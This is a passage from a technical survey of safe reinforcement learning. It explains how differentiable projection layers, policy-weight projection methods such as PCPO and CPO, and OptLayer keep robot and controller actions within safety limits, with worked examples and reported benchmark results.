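With several constraints the layer can no longer rely on a formula for $u^\star$, but it can still differentiate the equations that $u^\star$ satisfies. Suppose the safe action set contains every $u$ with $Au = b$ and $Gu \le h$. A point $u^\star$ is the projection of $\hat u$ exactly when there are *multipliers* $\nu$ and $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

$$
\begin{aligned}
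u^\star - \hat u + A^\top \nu + G^\top \lambda &= 0,\\
Au^\star = b, \qquad Gu^\star &\le h,\\
\lambda_i\,(Gu^\star - h)_i &= 0 \quad \text{for every } i .
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Each multiplier measures how hard its constraint pushes the action away from $\hat u$. The first line sets the total displacement equal to the sum of these pushes, and the last line allows an inequality constraint to push only if the action is on its boundary. In the example above, the single multiplier is $\lambda = 0.5$.

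Now change the raw action by a tiny amount $d\hat u$. The conditions must still hold afterwards, so the changes in the two sides of each equation must match. The network's weights don't affect $A$, $b$, $G$ or $h$, so these stay fixed, and the changes satisfy

$$
\begin{bmatrix} I & G^\top & A^\top \\ \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,G & \mathrm{diag}(Gu^\star - h) & 0 \\ A & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} du \\ d\lambda \\ d\nu \end{bmatrix}
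=
\begin{bmatrix} d\hat u \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix},
$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(\cdot)$ puts the entries of a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. By the *implicit function theorem*, if the matrix on the left is invertible, then $u^\star$ is a differentiable function of $\hat u$ in the neighbourhood, and solving this linear system gives its derivative. For the example the system reads $du + (1,1)\,d\lambda = d\hat u$ and $0.5\,(du_1 + du_2) = 0$. So $d\lambda = (d\hat u_1 + d\hat u_2)/2$ and $du_1 = (d\hat u_1 - d\hat u_2)/2$, which matches the Jacobian from the formula.

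The general solution has a simple shape. Constraints that don't push drop out. If $M$ collects the rows of the equalities and of the inequalities that do push, and these rows are independent, then

$$\frac{\partial u^\star}{\partial \hat u} = I - M^\top (M M^\top)^{-1} M .$$

This matrix keeps movement along the pushing constraints and removes the rest. When there are as many independent pushing constraints as action components, it removes all movement. For example, if we add $u_2 \ge 0$ to the constraint $u_1 + u_2 \le 2$, the raw action $(4,-1)$ projects to the corner $(2,0)$. Every nearby raw action projects to the same corner, so the Jacobian is zero.

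Training requires only the Jacobian's product with the critic's gradient. In practice, the software computes this product by solving a single linear system with the transposed matrix, without ever building the whole Jacobian.

### Solvers as network layers

Amos and Kolter turned this calculation into a practical layer for quadratic programs. Their solver, qpth, uses an interior-point method. It starts with rough guesses for the action and the multipliers, then improves them together by repeatedly solving a linear system built from the KKT conditions. It stops when the remaining error is negligible, so the result is the true projection up to numerical precision.

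The slowest part of each iteration is factorising a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of its size. The backward pass needs essentially the same matrix, so it can reuse the last factorisation and adds almost no time. Qpth also solves many problems in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), which suits training because each update typically uses a batch of states. For a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequality constraints, Amos and Kolter report 0.18 seconds, against 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi on an ordinary processor.

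Factorisation time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling that number multiplies the time by about eight. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit below 1,000 dimensions, or far fewer for real-time use. This limit matters most for methods that project whole plans, since the number of variables grows with the planning horizon $T$.

Jin, Mou and Pappas (2021), in *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming*, estimate that differentiating the KKT conditions of a control problem with $T$ steps takes computation at least on the order of $T^2$. The computation in their method grows in proportion to $T$, because each step of a plan directly affects only the next one. Instead of projecting, the method adds a barrier term such as $-\epsilon \ln(2 - u_1 - u_2)$ to the objective. This term grows without bound as the action approaches the limit from inside. Adding it to the projection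 problem for $(2,1)$, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, would give about $(1.49, 0.49)$, just inside the limit instead of on it.

OptNet handles only quadratic programs, and users have to put their problem into its standard form by hand. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) removed both restrictions with a library called cvxpylayers. The user writes the constraints in ordinary mathematical notation. The software translates them into a *cone program*, a standard form that covers all convex problems, then calls a solver and translates the answer back. Both translations are linear up to a constant, so they are easy to differentiate, and the implicit function theorem gives the derivative of the solver's output. The library accepts curved constraints such as $\lVert u \rVert \le 1$, which no finite set of linear inequalities can express exactly for an action with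 two or more components.

The library also needs a rule for points where the derivative doesn't exist. At $\hat u = (1,1)$ in the earlier example, the action touches the constraint but $\lambda = 0$, so the row $(\lambda G,\; Gu^\star - h)$ contains only zeros and the matrix is not invertible. Agrawal and colleagues use a least-squares solution in such cases. For the KKT system above, this would give a Jacobian with 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, which is a weighted average of the Jacobians on the two sides of the constraint. Their software solves a different but equivalent system, so its numbers may differ.

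In their tests, cvxpylayers' generality did not slow it down much. It was about as fast as qpth on dense problems with 128 variables, and roughly five times faster on problems with 1,024 variables and mostly zero coefficients, because qpth can't take advantage of the zeros. Even so, Donti and colleagues wrote their own solver for the curved constraints in their stability method to save computation.

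### A formula that always satisfies the constraints

Three newer methods try to avoid the cost of a general solver. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, return to a closed formula. For constraints $b^l \le Au \le b^u$ that may change with the state, their layer outputs

$$u = \hat u + A^+\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b^l - A\hat u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(A\hat u - b^u)\big], \qquad A^+ = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

Because $AA^+ = I$, the correction moves the value of every violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the values of the satisfied ones unchanged. The output therefore meets all constraints, up to rounding error, from the first step of training. Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the formula without solving a KKT system.

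However, HardNet's output is generally not the nearest safe action, and a constraint that doesn't affect the true projection can change both the output and the gradient the network learns from. Suppose we add the constraint $u_1 \le 3$ to $u_1 + u_2 \le 2$, again with $\hat u = (2,1)$. The raw action already satisfies the new constraint, so the true projection is still $(1.5, 0.5)$. But HardNet must keep $u_1$ at 2 while it reduces the sum to 2, so it outputs $(2,0)$. In this region, the second raw component no longer affects HardNet's output, whereas both components affect the true projection equally.

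The formula also requires the rows of $A$ to be independent, so $A$ can't have more rows than the action has components. In the earlier example of two heating circuits, the minimum and maximum for each circuit use up both rows, which leaves none for the capacity of the shared boiler. For such cases, and for curved constraints, Min and Azizan propose HardNet-Cvx, a variant that computes the true projection with a solver such as qpth or cvxpylayers. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* builds its projection layer on this variant.

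Min and Azizan prove that, under mild technical conditions, a large enough network with either version of the constraint layer can still approximate any function that satisfies the constraints. For the true projection, this is because projecting onto a convex set never moves a point further from any member of the set. If the raw output is close to a safe target, the projected output is at least as close.

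One HardNet experiment trains networks to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. HardNet is mainly compared with DC3, a 2021 method by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter that computes some variables from the equalities and then takes gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequalities. HardNet's average objective was −14.10, compared with −12.57 for DC3 and −14.28 for a conventional optimiser (lower is better). It took 6.7 milliseconds on the test set, compared with 9.6 for DC3 and 1,182 for the optimiser.

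### An iteration that approaches the projection

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) approximates the true projection using steps that need less computation. It gives each inequality an extra variable, such as $a = u_1 + u_2$, which splits a hard set of constraints into two easy ones. One contains only linear equations, including the definition of $a$, and the other contains only simple bounds, such as $a \le 2$. Each set has a formula for projecting onto it. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm alternates between these two projections while pulling the result towards the raw action. The iterates converge to the true projection if some point satisfies the constraints with some margin.

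Stopping the algorithm early can leave an inequality slightly violated. For $\hat u = (2,1)$ and the constraint $u_1 + u_2 \le 2$, starting from the raw action with one simple choice of settings, the sum $u_1 + u_2$ is 3, then 2.33, 2.11 and 2.04. The excess shrinks to a third at every iteration but never reaches zero. Πnet always ends at a point that satisfies the linear equations, so equality constraints hold exactly and inequalities only approximately. A designer who can't accept any excess could set the limit in the layer slightly below the real one.

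For the backward pass, Grontas and colleagues treat the final iterate $s$ as a fixed point. If one iteration is the function $\Phi$, then at convergence $s = \Phi(s, \hat u)$, and the implicit function theorem gives

$$\Big(I - \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial s}\Big)\,ds = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \hat u}\,d\hat u .$$

In the example, this gives the same Jacobian as the KKT conditions. A second iterative method solves the equation approximately, and each of its steps takes about as much computation as a step of the forward pass. Because the layer stops after a fixed number of iterations, the gradient is also approximate.

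Grontas and colleagues tested problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. They counted an answer as correct if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the objective was within 5% of the best value. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of test problems. When they replaced their solver with JAXopt's general-purpose solver for quadratic programs, training on the large problems took about 14 hours and the answers were significantly worse. Part of the gap in quality may be because the JAXopt version made 12 passes through the data, while Πnet made 50. They also used Πnet to plan vehicle movements over 750 steps, with about 9,000 variables and constraints, well beyond the size that Amos and Kolter considered practical for OptNet.

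### Seeking any safe action

The constraints themselves don't require the *nearest* safe action, and Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, drop that requirement. Their layer starts at the raw action and minimises the total violation

$$\phi(u) = \lVert Au - b \rVert^2 + \lVert \max(Gu - h, 0) \rVert^2,$$

written here for linear constraints, though the method also accepts curved and non-convex ones. This function is zero at every safe action, so the search stops at whichever one it reaches first.

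With only the constraint $u_1 + u_2 \le 2$, gradient descent from $(2,1)$ approaches the projection $(1.5, 0.5)$ in a straight line. With a second constraint $u_1 \le 1$, the nearest safe action is $(1,1)$, but gradient descent in very small steps ends near $(1, 0.73)$ because it lowers $u_2$ further than necessary while both constraints are violated. To discourage such overcorrection, Nguyen and Donti add the squared distance between the raw and the corrected output to the training objective. This teaches the network to propose outputs that need little correction, but does not turn the correction into a projection.

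FSNet also needs a different method for computing the gradient. Implicit differentiation works for a projection because $\hat u$ appears in the KKT conditions. In FSNet, $\hat u$ is only the starting point of the search and doesn't appear in the condition that the answer satisfies, which is zero violation. Nguyen and Donti therefore *unroll* the search, recording its steps and applying the chain rule through them. Recording every step takes a lot of memory, so they record only the first few and ignore the effect of the later ones on the gradient. They prove that the resulting error shrinks exponentially with the number of recorded steps if $\phi$ curves upwards strongly enough near the solution.

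Their guarantee of reaching a safe point also requires that a safe point exists and that the slope of $\phi$ stays steep enough wherever some violation remains. Under these conditions, the violation falls exponentially with the number of steps. Non-convex constraints can break the slope condition, for instance when the search gets stuck at a local minimum where the violation is small but not zero. In the experiments, which included non-convex problems, violations were consistently close to zero.

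The studies disagree about how well DC3 satisfies inequalities. Min and Azizan report no violations, to one decimal place, on problems with 100 variables. Nguyen and Donti found that it violated inequality constraints in all of their convex problem classes, which had the same number of variables and constraints. Grontas and colleagues call its errors on their largest problems too big for any meaningful application. All three groups report that DC3 depends heavily on the size of its correction steps, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The disagreement also shows that when a method has no guarantee, low violations on one benchmark are weak evidence of low violations on another.

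### What the speed figures mean for a controller

Nguyen and Donti compared FSNet with conventional solvers on 2,000 convex problems solved in parallel, running the networks on a GPU and the conventional solvers on a CPU. FSNet was 30 to 1,000 times faster than the conventional solvers. True projection with qpth was about 113 times slower than FSNet and 3.6 times slower than solving the original problem with a conventional solver. When Nguyen and Donti solved quadratic programs one at a time, the conventional solver OSQP was faster than FSNet.

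Training in reinforcement learning processes many states at once, so the batch figures apply. A controller in a real building or robot usually handles one state at a time, so the one-at-a-time figures matter more there, and the newer layers' advantage can shrink or disappear. The test problems also had 100 variables or more, while a single robot's action may have fewer than ten.

Min and Azizan's control experiment is closer to such a system. They steered a simulated wheeled robot around two elliptical obstacles, with one linear constraint on the action for each obstacle. Solving a quadratic program at every state to correct a hand-designed controller took 579 milliseconds on their test, while HardNet took 2.7. Neither method violated the constraints. HardNet's average cost was also lower, at 519 against 948, but the solver didn't cause that difference. Only HardNet's controller had learned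 to reduce the cost over a whole trajectory. A plain network without a constraint layer took 0.2 milliseconds and reached a cost of 422, but with large violations.

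## How is a limit on average cost enforced by projection?

Because a limit on average cost, $J_c(\pi) \le d$, doesn't restrict any single action, Yang and colleagues project the policy instead. Their method, Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization or PCPO, alternates between collecting runs with the current policy $\pi_k$ and updating its weights $\theta_k$ in two steps, one for reward and one for cost. (*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) presents a different method, based on penalties, with the same abbreviation.)

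### The two steps of an update

Both steps use the *advantage* $A(x,u) = Q(x,u) - V(x)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The cost advantage $A_c$ uses costs in place of rewards, so it is positive for actions with above-average cost.

The first step uses an existing algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, to find the policy with the highest average advantage among those close to the current one. The search stays close because data from the current policy are a poor guide to a very different one. Yang and colleagues measure closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $m$ apart, it equals $m^2/2\sigma^2$. The policies whose average divergence from the current policy over the visited states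 is at most a step size $\delta$ form the *trust region*. Yang and colleagues set $\delta = 10^{-4}$, which lets the mean of a bell curve move by about 1.4% of its standard deviation per update.

The second step projects the intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; D(\pi, \pi_{k+1/2}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_k,\,u\sim\pi}\big[A_c(x,u)\big] \le d .$$

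The left-hand side of the constraint is the new policy's predicted cost. The distance $D$ is either the $L^2$ (straight-line) distance between the weights or the KL divergence between the policies.

Neither step has an exact solution for a neural network, so Yang and colleagues use approximations that are accurate for small changes. They treat reward and cost as linear in the weights and the KL divergence as quadratic. Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted reward, $a$ the gradient of the predicted cost, and $b = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly a change in the weights changes the policy's behaviour. The update is then

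$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + p - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{a^\top p + b}{a^\top L^{-1} a}\right) L^{-1} a, \qquad p = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}\; H^{-1} g ,$$

with $L = I$ for the $L^2$ distance and $L = H$ for the KL divergence. The vector $p$ is the reward step. The last term is the correction for a single linear constraint, as in a projection layer, but it acts on weights instead of actions. The result simply replaces the old weights, so no gradient passes through the projection.

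Suppose, as a made-up example, that a network has two weights and that changes to them are measured in some small unit. Let $g = (3,4)$, $2\delta = 13$, and let $H$ have 1 and 4 on its diagonal, so that changing the second weight produces four times the divergence of an equal change to the first. The reward step is then $p = (3,1)$. If $a = (1,1)$ and the current policy is 2 below the limit, this step would raise the cost by 4, which is 2 too much. The $L^2$ projection takes 1 from each weight and gives $(2,0)$. The KL projection takes 1.6 from the first weight and 0.4 from the second, giving $(1.4, 0.6)$, because changing the first weight affects the policy's behaviour less.

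The choice of distance also affects where training stops. Yang and colleagues show that, when the policy is at the cost limit, the KL version stops where $g$ is parallel to $a$, which is also a condition for the best policy under the constraint. The $L^2$ version stops where $H^{-1}g$ is parallel to $a$, which can be too early. If the cost gradient in the example were $(3,1)$ and the policy were exactly at its limit, the $L^2$ projection would cancel the reward step completely. But the change $(-1,3)$ would increase the predicted reward by 9 without changing the predicted cost.

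### Why violations remain possible

Yang and colleagues' guarantee builds on a result by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Its starting point is an exact identity for the difference in cost between any two policies:

$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi',\,u\sim\pi'}\big[A_c(x,u)\big].$$

The limit applies to average cost over the states that the new policy visits, but the constraint in the projection uses states from the current policy because only those have data. If the new policy drives a robot into a corridor that the current policy never entered, the constraint leaves out any costs incurred there.

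Two policies that act almost alike visit similar states, which limits the error. Achiam and colleagues show that the difference in visited states is at most proportional to the average difference in actions, which in turn is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. For a policy that starts within the limit, Yang and colleagues obtain

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \max_x \big|\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi_{k+1}} A_c(x,u)\big| .$$

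One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up costs over time. The other comes from small differences in action, which accumulate along a run and lead to different states.

The second term is the violation the theorem permits. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, it equals $140\epsilon$. If every unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound once $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.7. The theorem also covers only the KL version and assumes an exact projection. The linear approximation and the estimation of $a$, $b$ and $H$ from a limited number of runs introduce further errors.

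### When the current policy is over the limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) has the same worst-case bound but handles reward and cost in one step. It finds the weight change $\Delta$ that maximises $g^\top\Delta$ within the trust region, subject to $a^\top\Delta + b \le 0$. In the two-weight example this gives $(0.2, 1.8)$, with a predicted reward gain of 7.8. The KL and $L^2$ projections gain 6.6 and 6, because they pick the policy within the limit that is nearest to the intermediate one, rather than the one with the highest predicted reward.

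CPO's two conditions can conflict. Within the trust region, the predicted cost can fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, a^\top H^{-1} a}$, which is about 4.03 in the example, so the update is infeasible if the current policy exceeds the limit by 5. Achiam and colleagues point out that the update sometimes remains feasible when the current policy violates the constraint, as it would in the example for an excess of 3. Yang and colleagues write as if every violation made the update infeasible.

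When the update is infeasible, CPO temporarily ignores the reward and reduces the cost as far as the trust region allows. If the policy starts 5 above the limit, the linear prediction puts it 0.97 above the limit after this update. PCPO always has a solution, because its second step doesn't have to stay in the trust region. Its KL version would return to the predicted limit with the change $(-4.2, -0.8)$, which has a divergence of 10.1, while the trust region allows only 6.5. The prediction is less reliable that far out, so for a policy that starts above the limit, Yang and colleagues' bound replaces $\delta$ with $\delta + b^2/(2a^\top H^{-1}a)$. The guarantee therefore weakens as the initial violation grows.

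Achiam and colleagues also build in a safety margin by constraining the sum of the cost and a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their experiments, this margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

### The results of 2020

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four simulated tasks, with five runs for each setting:

- In *Gather*, a robot collects green apples and may pick up only a limited number of red fruit.
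- In *Circle*, a robot earns reward for moving in a wide circle but has to stay in a narrower region.
- In *Grid*, the policy controls traffic lights to let as many cars through as possible, and no light should stay red for more than 7 seconds in a row.
- In *Bottleneck*, it steers a fleet of autonomous cars through a merge, and human drivers should not be stuck at low speed for more than 10 seconds.

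The first two tasks used a simple point-shaped robot and a four-legged robot called Ant. Yang and colleagues report that, averaged over the tasks, PCPO had about 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and 15% more reward than earlier methods. It was also the only method that learned policies within the limit on every task. At equal reward, PCPO accumulated 66 times fewer violations than CPO for the point robot in Circle, 15 times fewer in Gather, and 5.4 times fewer in Bottleneck.

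The small step size, $\delta = 10^{-4}$ for all methods, may have contributed to this gap. The cost reduction in CPO's recovery step is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, while PCPO's correction depends on the size of the violation, so a small $\delta$ slows CPO's return to the limit much more than PCPO's.

### An average limit as a condition on each action

The same average-cost limit can also give a condition on single actions. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, start from a policy $\pi_B$ that already meets the limit, such as the result of the previous update. In the simplest form of their method, an action $u$ is acceptable in state $x$ if

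$$Q_c(x,u) - Q_c(x,\pi_B(x)) \le \beta, \qquad \beta = (1-\gamma)\big(d - J_c(\pi_B)\big),$$

where $Q_c$ is the expected future cost of taking an action once and then following $\pi_B$. The left-hand side is therefore the extra cost of deviating from $\pi_B$ for one step. If the limit is 2, $\pi_B$ has an average cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, each action may add at most 0.01.

By the exact identity above, $J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_B)$ is the average of the extra cost on the left-hand side over the states that the new policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. If the extra cost is at most $\beta$ in *every* state, its average is also at most $\beta$, whichever states the new policy visits, so the new policy's cost is at most $d$. This removes the source of error accounted for in PCPO's bound.

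Chow and colleagues express the condition through a function $L(x)$, the expected cost of following $\pi_B$ from $x$ plus the unused budget $d - J_c(\pi_B)$. An action is acceptable if

$$c(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(x')] \le L(x),$$

where $x'$ is the next state. They call $L$ a Lyapunov function by analogy with the energy-like functions in stability proofs, but here it tracks a cost budget and doesn't show that the system settles down.

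The condition is stricter than the original limit. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.5 to the expected cost and the robot takes it only once per run. The spare budget of 1 would cover this, but the condition forbids the shortcut because 0.5 is more than the allowance of 0.01. An allowance that varies between states could avoid the problem in principle, though it is harder to compute.

Near $\pi_B(x)$, the cost estimate is approximately linear in the action. If $\eta$ is its gradient there, the condition becomes one linear inequality, and the projected action is

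$$u^\star = \hat u - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\eta^\top(\hat u - \pi_B(x)) - \beta}{\eta^\top\eta}\right)\eta .$$

This projection is a layer that the policy gradient passes through during training, unlike PCPO's projection. The guarantee now depends on a learned estimate of $Q_c$ and on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as the raw action moves away from $\pi_B(x)$.

Chow and colleagues compared this layer with a version that projects the weights instead of the actions. The weight version applies the condition averaged over sampled states, which is essentially the same constraint as CPO's. On simulated robots, projecting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than projecting weights. They represented CPO by their own weight projection combined with a different training algorithm, so the results don't show how the layer compares with the original CPO.

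Chow and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to navigate indoors with a limit on the total impact energy of its collisions. In simulation, every method exceeded this limit at the end of training. They attribute this to estimation errors, randomness and a very strict threshold. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal more often than the alternatives. They then ran the policy with the projection layer on a real robot, which drove about 500 metres through an office, avoided people and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path.

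### Later comparisons

Later experiments don't reproduce PCPO's advantage. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) keeps PCPO's two steps but drops the linear and quadratic approximations. Its method, CUP, carries out both steps by ordinary gradient descent, which avoids computing with $H^{-1}$. CUP also adds a margin for prediction error to the predicted cost, which grows with the distance from the current policy.

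CUP's average cost over ten runs stayed within the limit on each of five tasks with simulated robots. PCPO's exceeded the limit on four tasks, with a cost of 175 against a limit of 103 for Ant and 74 against 24.5 for a swimming robot. CPO exceeded the limit on three of those four tasks, by less than PCPO each time. On the fifth task, with a one-legged robot called Hopper, PCPO stayed far below the limit but earned a reward of only 215, compared with 2,026 for CUP.

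Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use the geometry of projection without carrying one out. They build on the Lagrangian method, whose cost coefficient reacts late to violations, so the policy tends to swing back and forth across the limit. CSPO therefore adds a penalty that acts only during a violation,

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0, b)^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2} ,$$

where $b$ is the predicted excess cost and changes with the weights, while $\lVert a\rVert$ stays fixed during an update. The shortest weight change that returns the policy to the linearised limit is $-(b/\lVert a\rVert^2)\,a$, and the penalty's gradient calls for a fraction $\alpha$ of exactly this change. Where the cost responds strongly to the weights, the correction is small, which avoids overshooting. Belouadah and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.85$ for walking and running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. They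 prove that the penalty leaves the solutions of the original constrained problem unchanged, since it vanishes wherever the policy meets the limit.

CSPO was tested on nine tasks, with five runs per task and a cost limit of 25. The table gives reward, then cost, for four of these tasks. PointGoal is a navigation task, and the other three reward forward movement while limiting speed.

| Task | CSPO | CPO | PCPO |
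|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232; 24.5 | 3,056; 19.6 | 1,729; 18.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,497; 18.0 | 6,213; 18.3 | 4,706; 14.7 |
| Hopper | 1,692; 7.1 | 1,639; 28.1 | 1,113; 22.5 |
| PointGoal | 23.8; 23.7 | 22.6; 26.9 | 19.8; 27.1 |

PCPO earned between 17% and 47% less reward than CSPO, and less than CPO on all four tasks. It met the limit on three of them. These results fit the criticism in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) that projection often makes policies too cautious. But in the 2022 experiments PCPO was mostly too lax. The studies used different tasks, limits and software, so they don't settle whether PCPO is generally too cautious or too lax, but they show that the 2020 figures don't reliably predict its performance elsewhere.

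Projection of weights has also been used to enforce limits on measures other than average cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) adds a neural network, whose output is initially zero, to a simple backup controller that is known to be safe. The method tests each proposed update on a set of critical scenarios and projects the update onto changes that should keep every safety measure within its limit. It adds a curvature term to cover the error of a linear prediction. For example, if a safety measure is 1 below its limit and rises with slope 1, a linear prediction allows a weight change of 1. If the measure may also curve upwards by up to the square of the change, the largest safe change is 0.62.

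Cao and colleagues also test the projected update before accepting it. If it fails, they assume more curvature and project again. Every accepted policy has therefore passed all the tests, which is stricter than requiring a low average cost but covers only the chosen scenarios. Because the method also runs the raw update, which may be unsafe, a designer would normally test in a simulator. Cao and colleagues have so far tried the method on two simple problems, a regression task with harmful training data and a basic control task with a malicious teacher. In both, it rejected unsafe updates and still improved its objective.

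## How are limits on each single action enforced?

A robot arm that may collide in one run out of a hundred is still a hazard, so its designer needs limits on every movement. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017, *OptLayer*) first tried penalties on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because rushing to the target earned more. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting position instead of reaching for the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but 200 halved the number of collisions. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the arm had to collide in order to learn, so Pham and colleagues used a layer that corrects each movement before the arm makes it.

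### From robot limits to linear inequalities

Their main experiments use the UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. An action $u$ is the change in the joint angles $q$ over the next time step, so $q_{t+1} = q_t + u$, and each step lasts $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds. Limits on position and speed then become simple bounds on each component of $u$:

$$q_{\min} - q_t \le u \le q_{\max} - q_t, \qquad \Delta t\,\dot q_{\min} \le u \le \Delta t\,\dot q_{\max}.$$

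Suppose a joint is at 1.5 radians, can turn no further than 1.6, and has a top speed of 2 radians per second. In a time step of 0.1 seconds, the speed limit lets it move 0.2 radians, but the position limit lets it move only 0.1.

Torque limits require the arm's equations of motion. The acceleration over the step is roughly $u/\Delta t^2 - \dot q_t/\Delta t$, which gives the torque

$$\tau \approx M(q_t)\Big(\frac{u}{\Delta t^2} - \frac{\dot q_t}{\Delta t}\Big) + b(q_t,\dot q_t),$$

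where $M$ describes how the arm's mass is distributed and $b$ covers gravity and similar forces. Both depend only on the current state, so the torque is linear in $u$. Moving one joint also loads the others, however, so clipping each component separately no longer gives the nearest allowed movement.

For collisions, let $\rho$ be the distance between a part of the robot and the nearest obstacle. Once $\rho$ falls below an outer distance $\rho_{\max}$, the layer limits how fast it may shrink:

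$$\dot\rho \ge -k\,\frac{\rho - \rho_{\min}}{\rho_{\max} - \rho_{\min}} .$$

With made-up values of $\rho_{\min} = 2$ cm, $\rho_{\max} = 10$ cm and $k = 0.4$ m/s, a gripper 6 cm from an obstacle may approach at up to 0.2 m/s, or 2 cm per step. At 4 cm, it may move only 1 cm closer per step. If it is closer than 2 cm, it has to back away. The arm's geometry determines how each joint movement changes $\rho$, and for small movements this relation is linear too.

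The UR5 has 36 joint constraints (upper and lower bounds on the position, speed and torque of six joints) and 20 collision constraints. Together they are written as $Gu \le h$, and a quadratic program finds the allowed movement nearest to the raw action. Pham and colleagues run ten iterations of an interior-point solver, although about five are usually enough. They read the joint limits automatically from the manufacturer's description file, but had to build simplified shapes for the collision checks by hand. The constraints can also conflict, for example when a joint is moving too fast to brake before its stop, so that no movement satisfies all of them.

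### Four ways to learn from a corrected action

Once a layer changes actions, the designer has to decide which version of each action the network learns from. Pham and colleagues compared four strategies, all using Trust Region Policy Optimization, which PCPO also uses for its reward step. The simulated arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle or itself. They trained the network with each strategy for 7,000 episodes of up to 100 steps.

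| Actions executed | Actions learned from | Episodes to an average reward of 700 | Time to that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Projected | Raw | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Projected | Projected | Never | Never |
| Projected | Both | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

Without the layer, the arm learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions. With the layer, no collisions occurred under any strategy. The layer added about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step.

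Learning from both the raw action and the projected action requires two updates. The first pairs the raw action with the reward minus a penalty of $\lVert \max(G\hat u - h, 0)\rVert$, which measures how far that action broke the limits. The second pairs the projected action with the reward without the penalty. The network therefore learns that the raw action was bad and which nearby action was better.

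Learning from projected actions alone failed, probably because the training algorithm is designed to learn from actions sampled from the current policy. Early in training, the corrections are large, so projection often produces an action the policy would almost never have sampled.

OptLayer's solver is differentiable, and Pham and colleagues present this as a basis for future end-to-end learning. But none of their four strategies passes the policy gradient through the layer. Each update uses stored states, actions, rewards and value estimates, and treats the stored action as fixed. Executing projected actions while learning from raw ones makes the projection part of the environment. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) describes OptLayer as differentiating through its projection,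 which doesn't match the training procedure in the original paper.

Their benchmark, which uses different training algorithms, does support two of OptLayer's findings. On a simulated walking robot with two constraints on its joint torques, the reward was 3,959 when the critic learned from raw actions and 4,102 with an added penalty for violations. When the critic learned only from projected actions, the reward was 856. In that case, training still used the critic to evaluate raw actions, for which it had no data.

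Pham and colleagues also tested their policies on a real UR5 robot arm. The policy trained without the layer reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon over. The policy trained on both actions, with the layer still running, reached the target and left the balloon standing. It also followed a target on a toy train and moved away when someone brought an obstacle close. The arm also learned a simplified reaching task from scratch next to a cake, which it never touched in six hours of training. In the trials with simulation-trained policies, a camera tracked the obstacles, so safety also depended on the camera locating them correctly.

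### Learning the constraint from data

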